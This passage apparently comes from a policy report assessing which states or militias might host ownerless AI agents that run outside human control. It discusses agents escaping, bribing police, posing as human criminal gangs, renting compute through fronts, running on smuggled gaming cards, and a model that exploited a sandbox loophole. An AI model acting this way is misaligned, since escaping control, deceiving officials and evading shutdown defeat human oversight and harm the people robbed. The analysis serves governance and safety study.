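North Korea's own hackers already bring in far more than agents could plausibly pay in rent. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) that they stole $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. That was 85 percent of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks worldwide, up from 7 percent in 2020. Most of it came from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $6.36 billion at the end of October in what ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) describes as the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. The FBI blamed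 North Korea two days later (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, 2026).

The hackers can't keep everything they steal. After the Binance theft, companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies and the security council of the Arbitrum network froze nearly $2.7 billion, but the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer to freeze them. Even that is more than the 133,000 sheltered copies in the earlier example would pay in a year.

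According to TRM Labs, five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that North Korea has stolen since 2017. A state that relies on a few very large thefts has good reason to choose its own targets. Attacks by agents it cannot command could also disrupt its hackers' plans against the same exchanges.

North Korea would be a poor place to run the agents. By South Korean estimates, it generates about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 4 percent of what South Korea generates, and sanctions prohibit the sale of advanced chips to it. Its internet traffic passes through a few links to China and Russia. In early 2022, a single American hacker repeatedly knocked North Korean websites offline. A victim of the agents could attack the same links without having to attack a data center.

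North Korea also permits no independent organizations, so it would be odd for it to tolerate software that took no orders. The case for it as a likely host is therefore weaker than *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* suggests. Its government would have most reason to deal with agents that could do something its hackers couldn't, and it would then want to copy the agents' weights.

### Russia might look away

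Russia already tolerates ransomware gangs that spare domestic targets, and it has accepted more collateral damage than most states with comparable cyber skills. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* cites NotPetya and Russia's nuclear threats during the invasion of Ukraine as signs of this. Russian officials might well ignore ownerless agents that local criminals had released.

Russia would have less reason than some other regimes to supply processors to AI agents it cannot command. Its intelligence services can run their own agents, and its banks and public services depend on networks that stray agents could attack. Russia could try to protect those networks by disconnecting from the global internet, which a 2019 law requires it to practice every year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Divided Internet*. But isolation can also disrupt services within Russia. When Russia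 began filtering traffic from Akamai, an American company that delivers web content for others, some Russian customers suffered disruptions, according to Risky Bulletin's *Yanluowang ransomware IAB pleads guilty*. Russia also requires foreign cloud providers to open local offices and register with the state, which would make it harder for Moscow to deny knowing who was renting out processors.

Russia has abundant electricity and large cryptocurrency mines, but most Bitcoin mining machines can't run a language model because their chips are built for a single calculation. Sanctions limit Russia's supply of chips that can run one.

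Russia's tolerance for armed groups also has a limit. In June 2023, the Wagner mercenary company, which the state had armed and paid, marched toward Moscow and shot down several Russian military aircraft. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later, and the government took over much of the organization. A state trying to regain control of ownerless agents would have no leader to remove and no soldiers to put on the army's payroll.

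### Iran would bring the retaliation home

For decades, Iran has used armed proxies in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen, partly so that its enemies would retaliate there instead of in Iran. AI agents in Iranian data centers would give those enemies a reason to strike Iran itself. The agents also wouldn't share Iran's aims, whereas Hezbollah largely does.

Iran has already fought a war with the United States in 2026, so the threat of sanctions probably does little to deter it, but it could still be bombed again. According to a study listed among CNAS's *Featured Reports*, the war took a "tremendous toll" on American munitions. This may make Washington slower to attack again, but Iran would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

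Iran is exposed to cyberattacks as well. During its June 2025 war with Israel, hackers with suspected links to Israel disrupted Bank Sepah, which serves the military. They also destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange. Ownerless agents that found similar weaknesses would add to the damage Iran already struggles to prevent.

Iran's experience with cryptocurrency mining comes closest to the trade a host would make. Iran legalized mining in 2019, which let it turn cheap electricity into money that was hard to block with sanctions. In May 2021, short of power, it banned mining for four months. President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85 percent of the mining in the country was unlicensed. The government had wanted revenue from miners, but many paid it nothing and it couldn't find them. AI agents that rented space under false names could cause the same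 problem.

### China has the machines and the most reason to refuse

China generates more electricity than any other country and probably has more AI processors than all other US rivals combined. But its payments, factories and public services run on networks that agents could attack, and its exporters sell to the countries that agents would rob. Its security services also have agents they can command, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

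Official Chinese texts treat loss of control as a danger to China. Thorbecke reports that AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

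Such texts can serve diplomatic purposes. Beijing also released the framework in English, which Thorbecke takes as a sign that it was meant for Western readers, and Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings about AI as "fearmongering". The *Qiushi* essay is harder to explain as diplomacy, because the journal's main audience is party officials. The position also fits the party's interests, since a government that censors the internet and suppresses independent organizations would be unlikely to welcome software that nobody controls.

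An agent escaping by accident in China is easier to imagine than Beijing deciding to harbor one. Thorbecke counts nearly 1,000 large language models there and notes that Chinese companies have put much of their effort into agents. During security testing, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox. If a Chinese agent escaped and kept running, Beijing's stated fear of losing control would give it a reason to stop the agent, but not necessarily to tell Washington.

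### Myanmar's scam compounds

Since the 2021 coup, Myanmar's army has been fighting dozens of armed groups, and militias control parts of the border. In fenced compounds there, criminal gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people abroad, often by faking a romance and then recommending a fake investment. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* says the compounds pay junta-aligned militias millions, if not billions, of dollars in return for impunity.

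Myanmar's scam compounds are a close human equivalent of harboring AI agents for rent. Militias profit without choosing the victims, and the junta can say it doesn't govern the area. The compounds have also survived considerable pressure. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, internet access and fuel to several border areas, and compounds switched to generators and Starlink. That October, Myanmar's army raided a large compound called KK Park, and SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers.

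A local host can lose power when the criminals it shelters rob people in a powerful neighboring country, as happened to some of these hosts. In Kokang, a region on the Chinese border, families allied with the junta ran compounds that defrauded Chinese citizens. After the junta failed to close them, China appears to have tolerated a rebel offensive that began in October 2023. The rebels took the regional capital about ten weeks later. Chinese police took custody of several members of the ruling families, and Chinese courts later sentenced some of them to death.

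A militia could power AI agents with generators. One copy of the mid-sized Qwen model needs two H100 processors, which use about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year before cooling. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,700, roughly a tenth of the cost of renting the processors. Getting the processors is much harder. A thousand copies need 2,000 of them, which would cost $50 million at $25,000 each, more than three years of the maximum rent in the earlier example.

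A militia would therefore be more likely to protect hardware that someone else had bought. For example, a scam gang might buy processors and replace some of its workers with agents. If the gang's leaders then fled after a raid elsewhere and left the machines running, the militia would be hosting agents with no owner. It might keep accepting payments from the agents without caring who had paid it before.

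### Small jurisdictions mostly sell paperwork

Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. Some register in a small jurisdiction and keep their machines elsewhere. Quasi Networks, for example, was a Seychelles company with servers in the Netherlands. If an agent ran on one of those servers, its host state would be the Netherlands, whose police could seize the machine, rather than the Seychelles, which supplied only the company's legal address.

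A small state could build data centers and sell real protection, but it would be easy to punish. In the 1990s, Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants, licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper. Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion from Russia passed through them in 1998. Other governments restricted dealings with Nauru and threatened to cut it off from international banking, and it abolished the banks within a few years. A small state harboring AI agents would probably give them up after the first serious threat, so the agents would have little reason to pay much for its protection.

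### The United States, seen from elsewhere

Other governments could suspect the United States of harboring agents, though American officials might regard harboring as something their rivals would do. The United States has more AI processors than any other country, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an American company's compute. If the Chinese or Iranian government traced an attack to a data center in Virginia, it would have reason to ask what the U.S. government knew.

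The United States has little need for ownerless agents. Its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, promises to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". American companies would also be attractive targets for any agent that needed money. However, few countries could punish Washington for leaving such agents alone, and it has tolerated armed groups before. In the 1960s, Cuban exiles raided Cuba from Florida, sometimes with American support and sometimes against the government's wishes.

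Other countries could also see a well-meant American policy as harboring. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Dean Ball opposes banning all ownerless agents and proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier instead. Law-abiding agents could keep trading. Agents that committed crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy, and the authorities could freeze their assets.

A country that adopted this system would knowingly allow ownerless agents on its territory. If a registered agent robbed a Brazilian bank, Brazil might blame the government that had let it operate. The register could help investigators find the agent, but it would prevent the host from saying it hadn't known the agent was there. Rivals with less open economies might call the system a haven, whatever its purpose.

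### Do the states with the least to lose have the least compute?

At the extremes, those with the least to lose from harboring agents also have the least computing power to offer them. North Korea and Myanmar's militias have little to lose from blowback or further sanctions, but they have very few advanced processors. The United States and China have the most processors and depend heavily on networks and trade. This pattern exists partly because sanctions that cut a country off from trade also cut it off from chips, and because companies build data centers where they expect customers. Russia and Iran fall in between.

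Electricity matters much less than chips for a small population of agents, because even a very poor state could spare enough power to run them. A thousand copies of the mid-sized Qwen model use about 12 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.05% of what North Korea generates.

Smaller models weaken the pattern. In Palisade Research's replication tests, the most successful open-weight model had 27 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. This much compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and the card runs the model more slowly than a data-center processor would. But gaming cards are much easier to smuggle than racks of H100s. If small models keep improving, a shortage of data-center chips will do less to stop willing regimes from hosting agents.

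Rented hardware weakens the pattern too. North Korea already places remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers pose as Americans at more than 300 companies, partly by keeping their work laptops in her home. Similar fronts could rent processors for ownerless agents. North Korea would then supply identities and launder money, but the host state would be the country with the processors. The agents would have less protection, because the host might shut them down as soon as it learned of them.

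Finally, more countries are acquiring compute. According to Lawfare, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national AI initiatives among them by January 2026. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a significant gap between such strategies and the capacity to carry them out. A government that has bought processors before finding customers might welcome a tenant that pays on time and wants privacy. But most of these countries need foreign suppliers for their next chips, and harboring agents could put that supply at risk.

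### Hosting that no government chose

A government could also end up harboring ownerless agents without deciding to. Hyperdimensional predicts that some agents will use bribery to get by. Suppose country A sends country B the address of a data center. B's foreign ministry passes it to the police, and a commander who takes money from the agents reports that the building is empty. The ministry believes the report and passes it on to A.

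B might still be legally responsible. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for what officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The bribe may be a private matter, but the commander used a police position to write the false report.

The agents might also pretend to be people. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* suggests that an agent could pose as a criminal group looking for computers in another country. Russia may be especially exposed to this deception because its officials are used to protecting criminals without asking many questions. They could mistake the agents for another ransomware gang and learn that it had no human members only when they threatened arrests.

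A single government agency could also protect AI agents even if national policy opposed it. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of China's security services. An ownerless agent posing as such a contractor might sell stolen data to one of those bureaus. The bureau would then have a reason to protect its supplier, even while Beijing was calling for AI to stay under human control.

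### What could change a regime's answer

War would reduce some of the drawbacks of harboring. A government already under attack has less to fear from sanctions, and it may care less about stray damage to third countries. But a state at war also has more need to choose its targets and the timing of its attacks, so it has more reason to prefer agents it can command. Harboring would become more attractive if the war left the state unable to use such agents. In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. A campaign that killed a country's hackers and engineers in the same way could leave it with ownerless agents as its only means of cyberattack.

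A ruler who expects to fall soon might release agents out of revenge or without regard for the later consequences. Similarly, Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in 1991 set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which did Iraq little military good. A collapsing regime couldn't protect the agents for long, so releasing them would be closer to sabotage than to harboring, and the next government would inherit them.

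Syria's case suggests that a desperate regime may still prefer a criminal business it controls. While the country was under heavy sanctions, people close to President Bashar al-Assad made large profits from captagon, an illegal amphetamine, and an army division led by his brother protected the trade. Arab governments readmitted Syria to the Arab League in May 2023, partly in the hope that it would stop the smuggling, but the smuggling continued. For years before it fell in December 2024, the regime needed money badly and had little trade left to lose, yet it relied on soldiers and relatives to run the business.

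Sanctions relief would make harboring agents less attractive by giving a regime trade and investment that it could lose again. A powerful patron could have a similar effect. North Korea does nearly all of its official trade with China, so a clear warning from Beijing might deter it more than another round of UN sanctions.

North Korea's interest would also depend on how long its hackers remain so successful. If exchanges learned to stop them, the government would lose its best alternative and might find rent from ownerless agents more attractive. But the same defenses would probably reduce how much those agents could steal, and therefore how much rent they could pay.
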